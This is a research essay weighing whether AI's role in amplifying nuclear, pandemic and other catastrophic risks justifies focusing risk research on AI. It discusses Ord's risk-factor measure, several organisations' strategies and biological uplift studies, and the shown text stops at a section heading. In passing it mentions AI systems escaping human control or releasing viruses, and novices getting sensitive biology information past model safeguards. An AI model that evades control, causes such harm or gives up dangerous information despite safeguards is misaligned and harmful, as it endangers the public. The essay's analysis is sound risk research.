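# AI as a risk factor for other catastrophes, and whether that justifies concentrating catastrophic-risk research on AI

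## The argument and who makes it

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills people or ruins lives on a global scale, such as a nuclear war, a severe pandemic or a supervolcanic eruption. Researchers set different thresholds for such events. Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the United Nations' disaster-risk office, use the loss of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, and admit that the figure is arbitrary. Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, in *Written evidence (RSK0063)*, a submission to a UK parliamentary committee, also mention a threshold of 10 million deaths. COVID-19 killed an estimated 6 to 20 million people, so it may meet the lower threshold, but 10 per cent of today's population is about 800 million people.

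An existential risk is the chance of an event that causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed a third of humanity might not be an existential catastrophe, because the survivors might rebuild. Since humanity cannot recover from an existential catastrophe, none can have happened yet, so researchers have no past frequency from which to estimate the risk.

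A hazard is something that does damage, such as a virus or a nuclear exchange. How much damage it does depends on what it hits. Avin and colleagues give the example of an earthquake, which becomes a serious risk only where people have built critical infrastructure that it can bring down.

Lists of the worst hazards now usually include AI, but in two different roles. The research organisation RAND (2024), working for the US Department of Homeland Security, assessed AI as one of six hazards, alongside asteroid and comet impacts, nuclear war, rapid climate change, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. Stauffer and colleagues started with a UN catalogue of 302 hazards and used 254 responses to a survey of specialists to identify ten hazards that could escalate to a global scale. They classed AI separately, with climate change, as a process that can create, modify or amplify other hazards.

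Most people who study hazards specialise in one of them, but a broad-mandate centre is founded to study catastrophic risks in general. A good example is the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, which the astronomer Martin Rees, the philosopher Huw Price and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up in 2012. According to the centre's *About us*, its research covers biological risks, environmental risks, AI and the management of extreme technological risk as a whole.

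### Five premises and a conclusion

Several organisations that began with a broad mandate now work mostly or only on AI. One possible justification is that if AI affects every other risk, then work on AI is indirectly work on all of them, so these organisations have not really narrowed their focus.

1. AI substantially changes the probability or the severity of other catastrophes.
2. The change covers most of the important hazards.
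3. AI done well could also make those catastrophes less likely or less severe.
4. Work on AI can alter these effects.
5. It does so better, per unit of effort, than work on the hazards themselves.

Therefore, people who want to reduce catastrophic risk should concentrate on AI.

Later sections test each premise. The five-step form is a reconstruction, since the organisations that use this reasoning in public tend to state only the first step or two, which are easier to grant, and leave the rest implicit. The first premise is that AI is a risk factor, meaning roughly something that raises the probability of catastrophe, often through other hazards. But a large risk factor can still be a poor focus for research and policy. Suppose AI doubled the chance of an engineered pandemic. Better vaccines might still cut that risk more cheaply than any work on AI systems could, partly because vaccines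 also help against pathogens that could be made without AI. Only premise 5 rules this out, and it is a claim about the productivity of research and policy, which evidence about AI's dangers cannot establish alone.

"Concentrate" is also vague. It might mean that a centre should drop everything else, or that it should put its next hire and next grant into AI while continuing its other work. The organisations described below differ a good deal on this.

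### Other reasons for working on AI

People have at least three further reasons for an AI focus, and they often run them together with the argument above.

Direct AI risk is catastrophe caused by AI systems that humans fail to control. If that risk is large enough, it justifies a great deal of work on AI even if AI has no effect on nuclear war or pandemics. The host of the podcast *Artificial Intelligence and You* calls AI both a "vertical" risk, meaning a hazard in itself, and a "horizontal" one, meaning a factor in other hazards. Short timelines are another reason to work on AI. If very capable systems are only a few years away, work on them cannot wait, though work on asteroids perhaps can. A third reason is neglect. If few people work on AI risk, an extra person achieves more. Neglect can also support premise 5, since early work in a field with few people tends to achieve more, but it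 is just as much a reason for someone who cares only about direct AI risk.

These reasons also call for different work. A person worried about losing control of AI systems will want research on alignment, which means making a system pursue what its developers intend. Alignment does little about a terrorist who asks an obedient system for help with a pathogen. The useful measures against that danger are limits on who gets access to which capabilities, and safeguards that make the system refuse. So an organisation that moved into AI because of its effect on other hazards, and then spent its time on alignment, would have changed its argument.

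The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) sorts opinion about AI's future into three camps. The "mirage" camp thinks AI is overhyped. The "normal technology" camp expects something like steam or electricity, powerful but manageable. The "autonomous power" camp expects systems that may escape human control. Direct AI risk is mainly a concern of the last camp. The cross-cutting argument can also appeal to the "normal technology" camp, because it requires only that AI make dangerous people more capable or fallible institutions more fragile. It therefore gives people who find talk of runaway machines far-fetched a reason to care about AI. Someone who takes the "mirage" view will probably reject premise 1.

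### Organisations that say AI amplifies other risks

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank founded in 2014 to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, gives the plainest statement of the early premises. Its *AI Convergence* observes that policy experts have usually studied dangerous technologies one at a time, assuming that they interact little. It describes AI as an exception, "uniquely capable" of combining with other technologies and amplifying their risks.

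The institute's examples cover four fields. In chemistry, AI systems could generate thousands of new toxic compounds, most of them absent from government watch-lists. In biology, language models could give many more people access to information about obtaining and weaponising pathogens. In cybersecurity, AI could help attackers find unknown flaws in software and automate their attacks. AI could also destabilise nuclear deterrence if states build it into nuclear command and control, if better surveillance exposes weapons that a country relies on keeping hidden, if cyberattacks reach the arsenals, or if AI-generated disinformation pushes a crisis towards escalation.

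For premise 1, this offers a list of mechanisms with no estimate of how much each one adds. It covers premise 2 only partially, because all four fields concern things that people do to one another deliberately or in a crisis, and volcanoes, asteroids and climate change are absent. The institute uses "uniquely" to compare AI with other technologies. If the comparison includes processes of every kind, climate change is a rival, and Stauffer and colleagues did put the two side by side. The institute asks only for a new policy approach to the intersections, which is a much weaker demand than that other fields should give way.

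Anthony Aguirre, the institute's president and chief executive, expressed the same idea in a May 2026 release from the Federation of American Scientists (2026). He called AI a "force multiplier" that is reshaping nuclear, biological, cyber and military risk at the same time, and faster than institutions can adapt. The release marked the end of an 18-month project that the institute and the federation ran together, with workshops that more than 300 people attended.

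*Converging Risks* was the project's main product, and it gives the slogan a structure. The Federation of American Scientists uses a common national security formula, in which risk equals threat times vulnerability times consequence. Threat means the actors who might do harm, including their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability means the weaknesses that let them succeed, and consequence means the harm that results. AI may raise all three at once by making attackers more capable, adding opaque and complicated systems that can fail, and shortening the time available to respond. Because the terms multiply, modest increases compound. If, for illustration, AI raised each term by a tenth, total risk would rise by about a third. AI can also lower risk, as when a defender reduces vulnerability by using it to find and repair software flaws, which is the kind of benefit premise 3 refers to.

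The Federation's view is interesting because it comes from outside the AI field. Scientists who had built the first atomic bombs founded it in 1945, and it still has a team that tracks nuclear weapons. But the Future of Life Institute paid for the report and the workshops, so the two organisations are not independent sources. The Federation recommends testing AI models and controlling access to them, but it also asks governments for public health plans and crisis communication protocols, which would be useful in a pandemic of any origin. These broader recommendations fit premise 4 well enough, but they fit less well with the idea that AI work should come first.

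The Future of Life Institute bases its priorities on both amplification and direct AI risk. It says in *Artificial Intelligence* that advanced AI could help people such as bioterrorists in the short term, and that in the longer term the danger "comes from greater intelligence itself", much as humans overpower other animals without depending on any particular weapon. The institute still lists nuclear weapons and biotechnology as focus areas, and in February 2024 it joined The Elders, a group of former statesmen and stateswomen, in an open letter about climate, pandemics, nuclear weapons and AI.

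### Organisations that narrowed to AI

The organisations that have moved furthest into AI mostly justify the move on grounds other than the cross-cutting argument.

80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that do the most good, announced in 2025 that it would focus its active effort on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or outperforms people across a wide range of tasks. It had ranked AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, so the change strengthened an existing focus. *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* gives four reasons: AGI may come soon, the risks are significant, people have done fairly little to reduce them, and there is a chance to have influence before laws and norms settle.

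80,000 Hours brings in amplification further down, to decide what stays in scope. It still plans to cover areas where AI increases other risks, such as biosecurity, but it will do little or no research on careers unconnected with AI, and it accepts that those areas will become more neglected as a result. It judges new work by how much it helps AI go better, not by how closely it relates to AI. This reverses the cross-cutting argument, since the Future of Life Institute looks at how AI affects nuclear risk, while 80,000 Hours looks at how nuclear work affects the arrival of AGI. When a reader objected that the world still needs specialists in nuclear and biological risk, an 80,000 Hours staff member agreed that their work remains important and said it fits the new strategy insofar as it bears on the risks surrounding rapidly advancing AI.

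The original announcement called AGI "by 2030" plausible. In early 2026, 80,000 Hours changed this to "within the next decade", explaining that it now thinks AGI is more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gives each period a probability below 50%. This makes the case for dropping other subjects somewhat less urgent, since research on other hazards has more time to produce results. The change matters less for amplification, because a system well short of AGI might already help someone write malware.

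The Institute for Law & AI has moved from broader research to working only on AI. Christoph Winter and Eric Martínez launched its predecessor, the Legal Priorities Project, at Harvard Law School in 2019 to find out where legal research could do the most good. According to the institute's *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, the group explored subjects from pandemic preparedness to institutional design, then narrowed its focus because it became convinced that AI was the highest-priority legal challenge of the time and saw a clear gap in rigorous legal work on it. The gap is an argument from neglect, but the institute does not spell out what made AI the highest priority. AI's potential to amplify other risks might be part of the reason, but the account does not depend on it.

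Convergence Analysis began in 2017 as a collaboration on strategy for existential risk in general. It later relaunched as an institute for AI scenarios and governance, reasoning that timelines to advanced AI had shortened.

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva comes closest to a centre that acted on the cross-cutting argument. Its founders set it up in 2021 to help the United Nations system reduce catastrophic risks of all kinds. In 2023, two of its staff, Maxime Stauffer and Konrad Seifert, co-wrote the briefing note that described AI as an amplifier of other hazards, and the institute narrowed its work to AI governance. The timing suggests that the argument influenced the decision, but Digital Watch's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance* gives a more general reason, that AI is among the most consequential technologies of our time. The briefing note also gave climate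 change the same status as AI, so amplification alone probably does not explain why the institute chose AI.

### Organisations that kept a broad mandate

Other centres accept that AI bears on many hazards but do not concentrate on it. The political theorist S.M. Amadae, an expert on nuclear security, became director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2025. The University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines* describes her centre's new textbook and open course on nuclear weapons. In her account, leaders with perhaps 15 minutes to decide might defer to AI systems, some of which tend to favour rapid escalation. She therefore accepts premise 1 for nuclear war, but treats AI as one influence among several, alongside the modernisation of arsenals and the weakening of alliances.

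The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2025) separately discusses climate change, biodiversity collapse, weapons of mass destruction, near-Earth asteroids and AI in military decision-making. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' 2026 statement on the Doomsday Clock, a symbolic measure of how close humanity is to destroying itself, lists AI alongside nuclear war, climate change and the misuse of biotechnology, without ranking it above them.

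Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre also use cross-cutting reasoning but reach a different conclusion. They call it "dangerously simplistic" to look only at individual hazards, and they recommend investing in systems where several risks meet, such as the power supply, the food system, and the means by which a society shares information and makes collective decisions. A reliable food supply would help after a volcanic eruption, a nuclear war or a crop failure, whether or not AI had contributed to it. Anyone who favours focusing on AI because it affects many risks therefore has to explain why it should take priority over these systems, which also affect many risks.

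The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Seth Baum co-founded in 2011, treats that comparison as a research problem. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum* outlines a project in which the institute studies all the catastrophic risks together. It combines quantitative risk and decision analysis with qualitative judgement to estimate the total risk and find which parts are most worrying. Under this approach, the centre might conclude that it should focus on AI, but only after analysing every hazard.

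## What a risk factor is and how to measure one

To study all the hazards together, a researcher has to put AI on the same scale as an asteroid or a virus. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to do this in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about existential risk. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) paraphrases his definition of a risk factor as a situation or event that may not be an existential risk itself, but that makes an existential catastrophe more likely or leaves people less able to respond to one. The opposite is a security factor, which makes such a catastrophe less likely, according to *Existential risk factor*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site about how to do good most effectively.

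The usual example of a risk factor is war between the world's most powerful countries. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity, so a repeat would be horrific without being an existential catastrophe. But it might lead countries to use nuclear or biological weapons, or to spend heavily on inventing worse ones.

### Ord's measure

Ord explained how to measure a risk factor in an interview that Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020) published as *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Imagine a button that guarantees there will be no great-power war in the next hundred years. How far would total existential risk fall if someone pressed it? Ord guessed about a tenth. He puts the total at one in six for the century, so great-power war contributes about one in 60, or 1.7 percentage points. In general:

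contribution of a factor = P(catastrophe, with the factor at its present level) − P(catastrophe, with the factor at its minimum)

Here P is the probability over some fixed period. The "present level" of great-power war is the current chance that one breaks out.

We can measure a risk factor's effect in percentage points of existential risk, so we can compare it directly with a hazard. Ord thinks asteroids pose far less than a 1% risk this century. Easing tension between the United States and China may therefore address a larger share of existential risk than tracking asteroids does, though tracking asteroids sounds much more like existential risk reduction.

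The forum post *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (poppinfresh, 2022) estimates the figure for war from its component probabilities. The model assumes a 35% chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers by 2100, and a better than even chance that someone invents a transformative military technology. If there is a war, it assumes a 30–70% chance that armies deploy the new weapons and a 0.5–25% chance that deploying them causes an existential catastrophe. Without a war, the ranges are 5–30% and 0.1–15%.

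A rough calculation illustrates Ord's subtraction, using 60% for the invention and the midpoint of every other range. The risk from new weapons is then about 3.8% in a century with a great-power war and 0.8% in a century without one. War accounts for the 3-point difference and has a 35% chance of happening, so it contributes about 1.1 points. The model's own result is 1–2%, close to Ord's, but that agreement is weak evidence because both figures rest on personal judgement. poppinfresh warns that the probabilities are not robust and reports that several of the academics consulted "kind of hated" the model. The model also leaves out feedback, such as new weapons making countries more nervous.

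The size of the hazards that a risk factor worsens limits how much risk it can add. Ord discussed this with Wiblin and colleagues in connection with climate change. He puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about one in 10,000 this century. If there were a one in 20 chance of extreme warming, and extreme warming made an existential natural pandemic ten times likelier, that would add less than 0.005 percentage points to total existential risk. But suppose ordinary warming strained governments enough to raise by a tenth the two biggest risks on his list, AI (one in ten) and engineered pandemics (one in 30). That would add more than a full percentage point. The same reasoning applies to AI's effects on other hazards. A long list of hazards that AI worsens is poor evidence that it adds a lot of risk, because one big hazard can outweigh all the small ones.

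The result also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. Ord counts existential catastrophes, but the same subtraction works for any threshold of severity. An AI system that helped a terrorist cause a pandemic with 100 million deaths would add to catastrophic risk on some definitions, but perhaps hardly at all to existential risk.

It is also harder to define a minimum for AI than for great-power war, where the minimum is a century without one. For AI, it could be a century with no AI, or one in which AI exists and does no harm. Suppose AI adds 3 points of pandemic risk by helping attackers and removes 1 point by speeding up vaccine development. Abolishing AI would then remove 2 points of risk, while a safeguard that only stopped AI from helping attackers would remove 3. Anyone who quotes a figure for AI's contribution should say which comparison they mean, but few people do.

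### Hazards, multipliers and the security formula

A hazard does the damage, and a risk factor changes the chance of damage. Some things, including climate change and AI, are both. Ord gives climate change about a one in 1,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe by itself, and guesses that as a risk factor it contributes between 0.1% and 1% to existential risk.

*On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* argues that whether something counts as an existential risk ("x-risk") or a risk factor depends on what a person is working on. Someone in biosecurity will see great-power conflict as an outside factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan will see bioterrorism as one. This seems right, and it doesn't undermine Ord's measure, which applies to anything we can imagine the world without.

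Security officials often call climate change a "threat multiplier", and people now use similar phrases for AI. The phrase suggests something that scales up existing dangers. Ord's term "risk factor" is broader, because it also covers things that create a new danger or weaken the response to an old one. "Multiplier" also suggests a large effect, though it can describe something that raises a risk by only 1 per cent.

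The Federation of American Scientists applies the formula risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence to AI. The formula is for breaking one risk into parts to find where to intervene, whereas Ord's subtraction compares total risk with and without one influence. The two also define risk differently. In the formula, risk is roughly expected harm, so an AI system that made small attacks twice as deadly would double it. On Ord's measure, the same system would count only if it made an existential catastrophe more likely. Because the formula starts from people who might do harm, it fits terrorists much better than volcanoes.

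The Federation cautions that the formula is a heuristic, not a literal equation, because its terms affect one another. Attackers adapt, and weaknesses shift as defenders respond. Suppose attacks on one power station succeed 10% of the time and attacks on another succeed 50% of the time. Attackers who choose between them at random succeed 30% of the time, but attackers who can tell which station is weaker succeed 50% of the time. Multiplying the average threat by the average vulnerability uses the 30% figure, so it understates the risk from attackers who can tell. An AI system that helped attackers choose their targets would therefore raise the risk even if the number of attackers and the stations' weaknesses stayed the same.

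### The case that existing AI is a risk factor

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI already qualifies as a risk factor, even without systems as capable as people. They wrote before ChatGPT came out, so they mostly had in mind the software that selects posts on social media, facial recognition, cyber tools and early language models. They draw a diagram of the causal routes from these systems to the existential risks Ord describes.

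AI acts as a risk factor mostly through rivalry between states. A government that fears losing an AI race may neglect safety, which raises direct AI risk, and may divert money and attention from other dangers. It may also end up in a war in which nuclear or biological weapons become tempting. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen include cyberattacks here too, since they think AI-assisted hacking matters for existential risk mainly because it disrupts relations between states.

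AI can also worsen other risks through its effect on information. Social media companies train their systems to hold people's attention, which tends to spread falsehoods and deepen political division. People who distrust their government are less likely to accept quarantine or vaccination in a pandemic. Political division also makes it harder for the public to agree on climate policy and for their representatives to pass laws about any long-term danger.

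The remaining routes have fewer steps. Someone might use AI to design a pathogen. Training AI systems uses energy and so adds to carbon emissions. Technology companies may gain enough political influence to distort government decisions. AI surveillance could help a repressive regime last indefinitely. On Ord's definition, that would be an existential catastrophe even if nobody died, because it would destroy humanity's potential.

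The evidence is best for the first link of each route. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite Russian disinformation in the 2016 US election and false claims about COVID-19 vaccines. The later links, from a misinformed public to a worse global catastrophe, are plausible inferences, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call the whole account a hypothesis. A route can also exist but have a tiny effect. They cite an estimate that training one language model produced 300,000 kilograms of carbon dioxide, which is less than a hundred-millionth of the world's annual emissions. Training runs have grown enormously since, but the arrow in the diagram doesn't show the size of the effect.

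They make a crude comparison by counting the arrows in their diagram. Rivalry between states affects five of their six sources of risk and surveillance affects only one, so they suggest that rivalry deserves more research. They call any such ranking speculative because the count ignores how strong each effect is. They also deliberately leave out AI's benefits, so the diagram couldn't show AI's net contribution to risk even if every arrow had a number. They expect AI to affect the risk from asteroids and supervolcanoes only by making societies generally worse at responding.

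*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) breaks routes of this kind into finer stages, so that researchers can assess each stage and design a safeguard for it. This should also discourage overconfidence, because a route with five stages, each with a 50% chance of happening if the previous one does, has only about a 3% chance of being completed.

### A worked example

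The table uses invented figures to illustrate what we can and cannot conclude about AI from Ord's measure. It gives the chance of each kind of catastrophe over the same period, both with AI as it is and with AI's harmful influence at its minimum.

| Catastrophe | AI at its present level | AI at its minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 4% | 3% |
| Pandemic | 3% | 1% |
| Direct AI risk | 3% | 0% |
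| Any of these | 9.7% | 4.0% |

The totals are slightly less than the sums because more than one catastrophe could happen. If the three are independent, the chance that none happens is 0.96 × 0.97 × 0.97, or 90.3%, which leaves a 9.7% chance of at least one. The same method gives 4.0% for the right-hand column.

AI therefore contributes 5.7 points. About half of this is amplification, meaning the extra point of nuclear risk and the two extra points of pandemic risk, and the rest is direct AI risk. The other 4.0 points would remain even if people eliminated every danger that AI creates. AI might still help to reduce them, for example by speeding up vaccine research, but that is a separate claim and needs its own evidence.

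On these figures AI is the largest contributor, but the other fields have more than the remaining 4.0 points to work on. Removing nuclear war from the left-hand column lowers the total by 3.8 points, and removing pandemics instead lowers it by 2.8. Removing both leaves only the 3% of direct AI risk, so nuclear and pandemic specialists could together eliminate 6.7 points, which is more than AI's 5.7. AI researchers and specialists in the other fields can both reduce the amplified risk. A safeguard in an AI system might prevent an AI-assisted pandemic, and so might a good vaccine.

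### Double counting

The contributions in the example are 5.7, 3.8 and 2.8 points. They add up to 12.3, although the total risk is only 9.7%.

The simplest case of such overlap is a catastrophe with two necessary causes. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a disaster that requires both advanced AI and a great-power war, perhaps because only a country at war would deploy a certain weapon. Removing either factor would eliminate the whole risk, so each contributes 2 percentage points on Ord's measure, and the contributions add up to 4 points for a risk of 2%. Both figures are correct, but as Ord told Wiblin and colleagues, each assumes that no other factor has been removed. Once one has been, removing the next may reduce the risk by less than its figure suggests. A funder who hears from both an AI institute and a peace institute would therefore be wrong to think that funding both could reduce the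 risk by 4 points.

This probably affects real estimates. In poppinfresh's model, more than 99% of the existential risk from great-power war comes from future weapons technology. Some of that technology may be military AI, and that part of the risk would also count in an estimate of AI's contribution. poppinfresh calls AI's share of this risk a key question but doesn't answer it.

The Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing up a joint effect, averages what each factor removes over every possible order of removal. Here it gives AI and war 1 point each. The shares now add up to 2, but they depend on how many causes the analyst lists. If the disaster also requires weak international institutions, AI's share falls to two-thirds of a point, though nothing about AI has changed. The method works for dividing up the risk but can mislead someone deciding what to do, because preventing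 AI's part would still remove the whole 2%.

### Why single out AI?

Many things meet the definition of a risk factor, including great-power war, climate change and weak institutions. A peace campaigner could argue that war affects nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the safety of AI development, so working on peace indirectly addresses all three. If that argument does not oblige everyone to concentrate on peace, the parallel argument about AI does not oblige them to concentrate on AI. One might call this the parity objection.

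Ord saw the problem when he introduced the concept, and called it "a dangerous observation". Even improving education might count as a security factor. He feared that people who cared about existential risk would drift into general good causes that already had many people working on them, and neglect specific dangers where an extra person could do more. So a defender of the cross-cutting argument has to find a relevant difference between AI and the other factors.

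One candidate is size. Ord's estimates of one in ten for AI and one in 60 for great-power war don't settle this, because his AI figure covers the direct risk from unaligned AI, while the cross-cutting argument is about AI amplifying other hazards. His estimates for those hazards add up to roughly one in 15, or 6.7 percentage points. To match the 1.7 points from great-power war through amplification alone, AI would have to be responsible for about a quarter of that. It might be, but the case rests on evidence about particular hazards, above all pandemics and nuclear war. The comparison also slightly favors war, since some of its 1.7 points probably come from making AI development more reckless.

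Knowing the size of each risk would not be enough to decide how to divide up the work, because tractability, meaning how readily work on a risk reduces it, also matters. *A critique of The Precipice* discusses Ord's principle that resources should go to each risk in proportion to its contribution when all are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is most tractable. The critique objects that Ord hardly tries to estimate tractability. Also, when factors share the same risk, their contributions add up to more than the total, and the principle gives no rule for splitting the shared part.

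Speed of change is a better candidate. AI capabilities have changed faster since 2020 than war, climate or institutions have, so an old estimate of AI's contribution is probably wrong. Ord reviewed the main risks again in *The Precipice Revisited*, about four years after his book. He thought language models would increase the danger from bioterrorism unless developers removed the relevant abilities. He saw this as speeding up an existing trend, in which people with less skill become able to use biotechnology, and not as a new kind of danger.

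But nuclear risk had also risen, for reasons that had little to do with AI. Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was nearing its end, and the MacArthur Foundation, which had supplied about 45% of the money for work on nuclear peace and arms reduction, had left the field. Estimated existential risk from climate change had fallen, partly because countries were emitting less than the worst scenarios assumed, and partly because climate scientists had narrowed their estimate of the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. Estimates of AI's contribution can also change because the risk has changed or because people understand it better, so a sharp rise may be partly due to people starting to study it.

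Fast change is a good reason to measure AI's effects often and to start work early, since laws and institutions take years to build. It does not show that AI adds much to the risk of other catastrophes, because an effect that starts near zero can grow quickly and still be small.

The last and weakest of the three candidates is generality, the idea that AI affects more hazards than anything else does. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's diagram starts from AI, but the part that connects to most hazards is rivalry between states, which existed long before AI and would continue without it. Weak institutions are more general still, since an incompetent government will handle both a volcanic winter and a pandemic badly. Generality also adds nothing to Ord's measure, which already includes every way a factor affects risk. Generality may appeal mainly because one safeguard could cover several hazards at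 once, but that depends on whether such safeguards exist and how well they work.

### What counts as "AI risk"

All these comparisons depend on what one files under "AI". In 2012, on the discussion forum LessWrong, Wei Dai (2012), in *Against "AI risk"*, asked why the forum and the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation, worried so much about one scenario, in which an AI system rapidly improves itself and brings about disaster. Dai listed five things that seemed to get less attention:

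- a disaster caused by biotechnology or nanotechnology
- a highly destructive war
- the spread of bad philosophies that override human values
- a population explosion of "uploads", which are computer emulations of human brains
- a single all-powerful upload that settles into a poor way of running the world

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, replied that most of these were "forms of AI risk by my lights". Both upload scenarios counted because brain emulations are artificial intelligence on standard definitions, and changes of values among posthumans counted too. Under Shulman's definition, about half of the scenarios Dai had listed as alternatives to AI became AI risks, though nobody had changed their mind about how likely the scenarios were.

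Besides relying on the definition, Shulman had looked into nuclear winter, biotechnology, asteroids and several other dangers, and judged what was left on the list to be smaller than AI risk or less neglected. That judgement depended partly on which outcome he counted. He thought the risk of a biological catastrophe was far larger than the risk of an existential one, but that the two risks were about equal for AI. Someone who cares about any disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people could accept all his estimates and still give biology much more weight than he did.

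Dai answered that most people who hear "AI risk" picture a newly built machine quickly destroying civilisation, and Shulman accepted that a newcomer to the forum would get that impression. An organisation that justifies its priorities by the total risk from AI could use the broad definition to show that the risk is enormous, then spend its money on this narrow scenario.

By contrast, people in the same circles have since remarked that nearly every route from AI to human extinction involves some other hazard, such as an engineered pandemic, a war or a collapse in food production. A hostile AI system would still need a means of killing people. Suppose that all of the direct AI risk in the worked example came from AI systems releasing viruses. An analyst could then record it as pandemic risk, which would rise from 3% to 6%, and leave the row for direct AI risk empty. AI's total contribution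 would barely change, because removing AI would still remove those pandemics, but amplification would go from half of that contribution to all of it. To distinguish direct risk from amplification, an analyst has to ask whether people had lost control of the AI system, regardless of which weapon it used.

Ord's measure handles that sort of relabelling, but it doesn't determine how broad a category to choose. AI is involved in more risk than language models are, computers in more than AI, and electricity in more than computers. Nobody concludes that catastrophic-risk researchers should concentrate on electricity, because there is no useful project of reducing electricity risk in general. Comparing particular projects, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and training a language model to refuse dangerous requests, avoids this difficulty because the result doesn't depend on how the projects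 are categorised.

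## Biological risk: how much AI adds

People who say that AI amplifies other hazards often cite pandemics first. Biology is also one of the few fields where researchers have run controlled trials of what AI adds, so it is an unusually good test of premise 1. So far, AI systems have outscored specialists on written tests of laboratory problem-solving, but in the largest trial in a real laboratory, beginners with AI completed the main tasks no more often than beginners without it.

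### From intent to pandemic

Someone who wants to start a pandemic has to know what to make and how to make it, get materials and equipment, have enough laboratory skill to produce a working pathogen, and release it in a way that lets it spread. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) notes that most attempts by non-state groups have failed because these steps are difficult. The paper came out of a June 2025 meeting of more than 50 experts.

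AI can help most with knowledge, since a chatbot can explain a method, compare plans and point out mistakes. It can help a little with laboratory skill. A user can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong, though someone still has to do the work by hand. AI can't supply materials, but it can advise on logistics.

How much AI adds to biological risk depends on where attempts usually fail. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of working out a sound plan and a 1% chance of carrying it out. An AI system that always supplied a sound plan would only double the chance of success, from 0.5% to 1%. One that didn't help with planning but raised the chance of carrying out the plan from 1% to 5% would increase the chance of success fivefold, to 2.5%.

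An accidental release requires fewer steps than a deliberate attack. Staff who work with a dangerous pathogen already have the knowledge, materials and skill, so the only remaining step is a leak. AI affects the risk of accidents mainly by changing how much dangerous research people do, and who does it.

### Language models and design tools

Two kinds of AI system are relevant to biological risk. Large language models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, are trained on enormous amounts of text and can answer questions on almost any subject. Scientists use biological design tools, which are trained on data such as protein structures and genetic sequences, to predict how molecules behave or to propose new ones. Participants at the Federation's meeting thought that language models might let more people attempt things that used to require an expert, and that design tools might extend what experts can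 do.

A beginner with a language model would probably try to copy a known pathogen. The model's help makes an attack more likely, but the disease would be one humanity has faced before. A design tool might help a skilled team make something worse than any natural disease, which matters more for existential risk.

Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* reported in August 2026 that a Stanford team had created new AI-designed viruses that can infect and kill the bacterium *E. coli*. These viruses could be very useful in medicine. Making a virus that infects bacteria is still many steps away from making one that infects people, and the team had to do a great deal of laboratory work by hand.

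The distinction between the two kinds of system is also becoming less clear. *Risky Business*, a Nuclear Threat Initiative survey of emerging capabilities, describes AI agents built around a language model and connected to biological tools and laboratory robots. The Federation adds that some companies run experiments for remote customers, and that not all of them screen requests for danger. If such services became good enough, a person might need much less skill. For now this is mostly speculation, and the trials described below all tested ordinary language models.

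### Tests on paper

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems that come up in virology laboratories. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties. Later models also score far above the experts. Anthropic reports in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.1 that the model scored 0.58 on a version of the test where experts average 0.22.

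The lead is smaller on some other tests. According to *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), the best model found 45.1% of the errors in a set of laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. On a more direct test of protocol troubleshooting, several models were 6 to 14 percentage points behind the experts.

These tests show that the knowledge is in the models. But specialists wrote the questions, and they knew which details to include. A beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which details matter or notice when the model's answer is wrong.

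*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners can extract biological knowledge from AI models. The team, mostly from the AI company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, recruited 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology experiments. Ten had backgrounds in subjects such as English and philosophy, and alternated between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and could program, and each worked either only with AI or only without it. Everyone could use the internet, and the longest tasks allowed up to 13 hours.

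Participants were 4.16 times as accurate with AI as without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. About 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. The models alone often did better than the people using them, so participants were not getting all they could from the AI.

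This is strong evidence that AI helps people answer hard questions on a computer. A fourfold gain is alarming if an attacker's main obstacle is knowledge, but it might hardly change the chance of a pandemic if the main obstacle is practical work.

### A trial in a real laboratory

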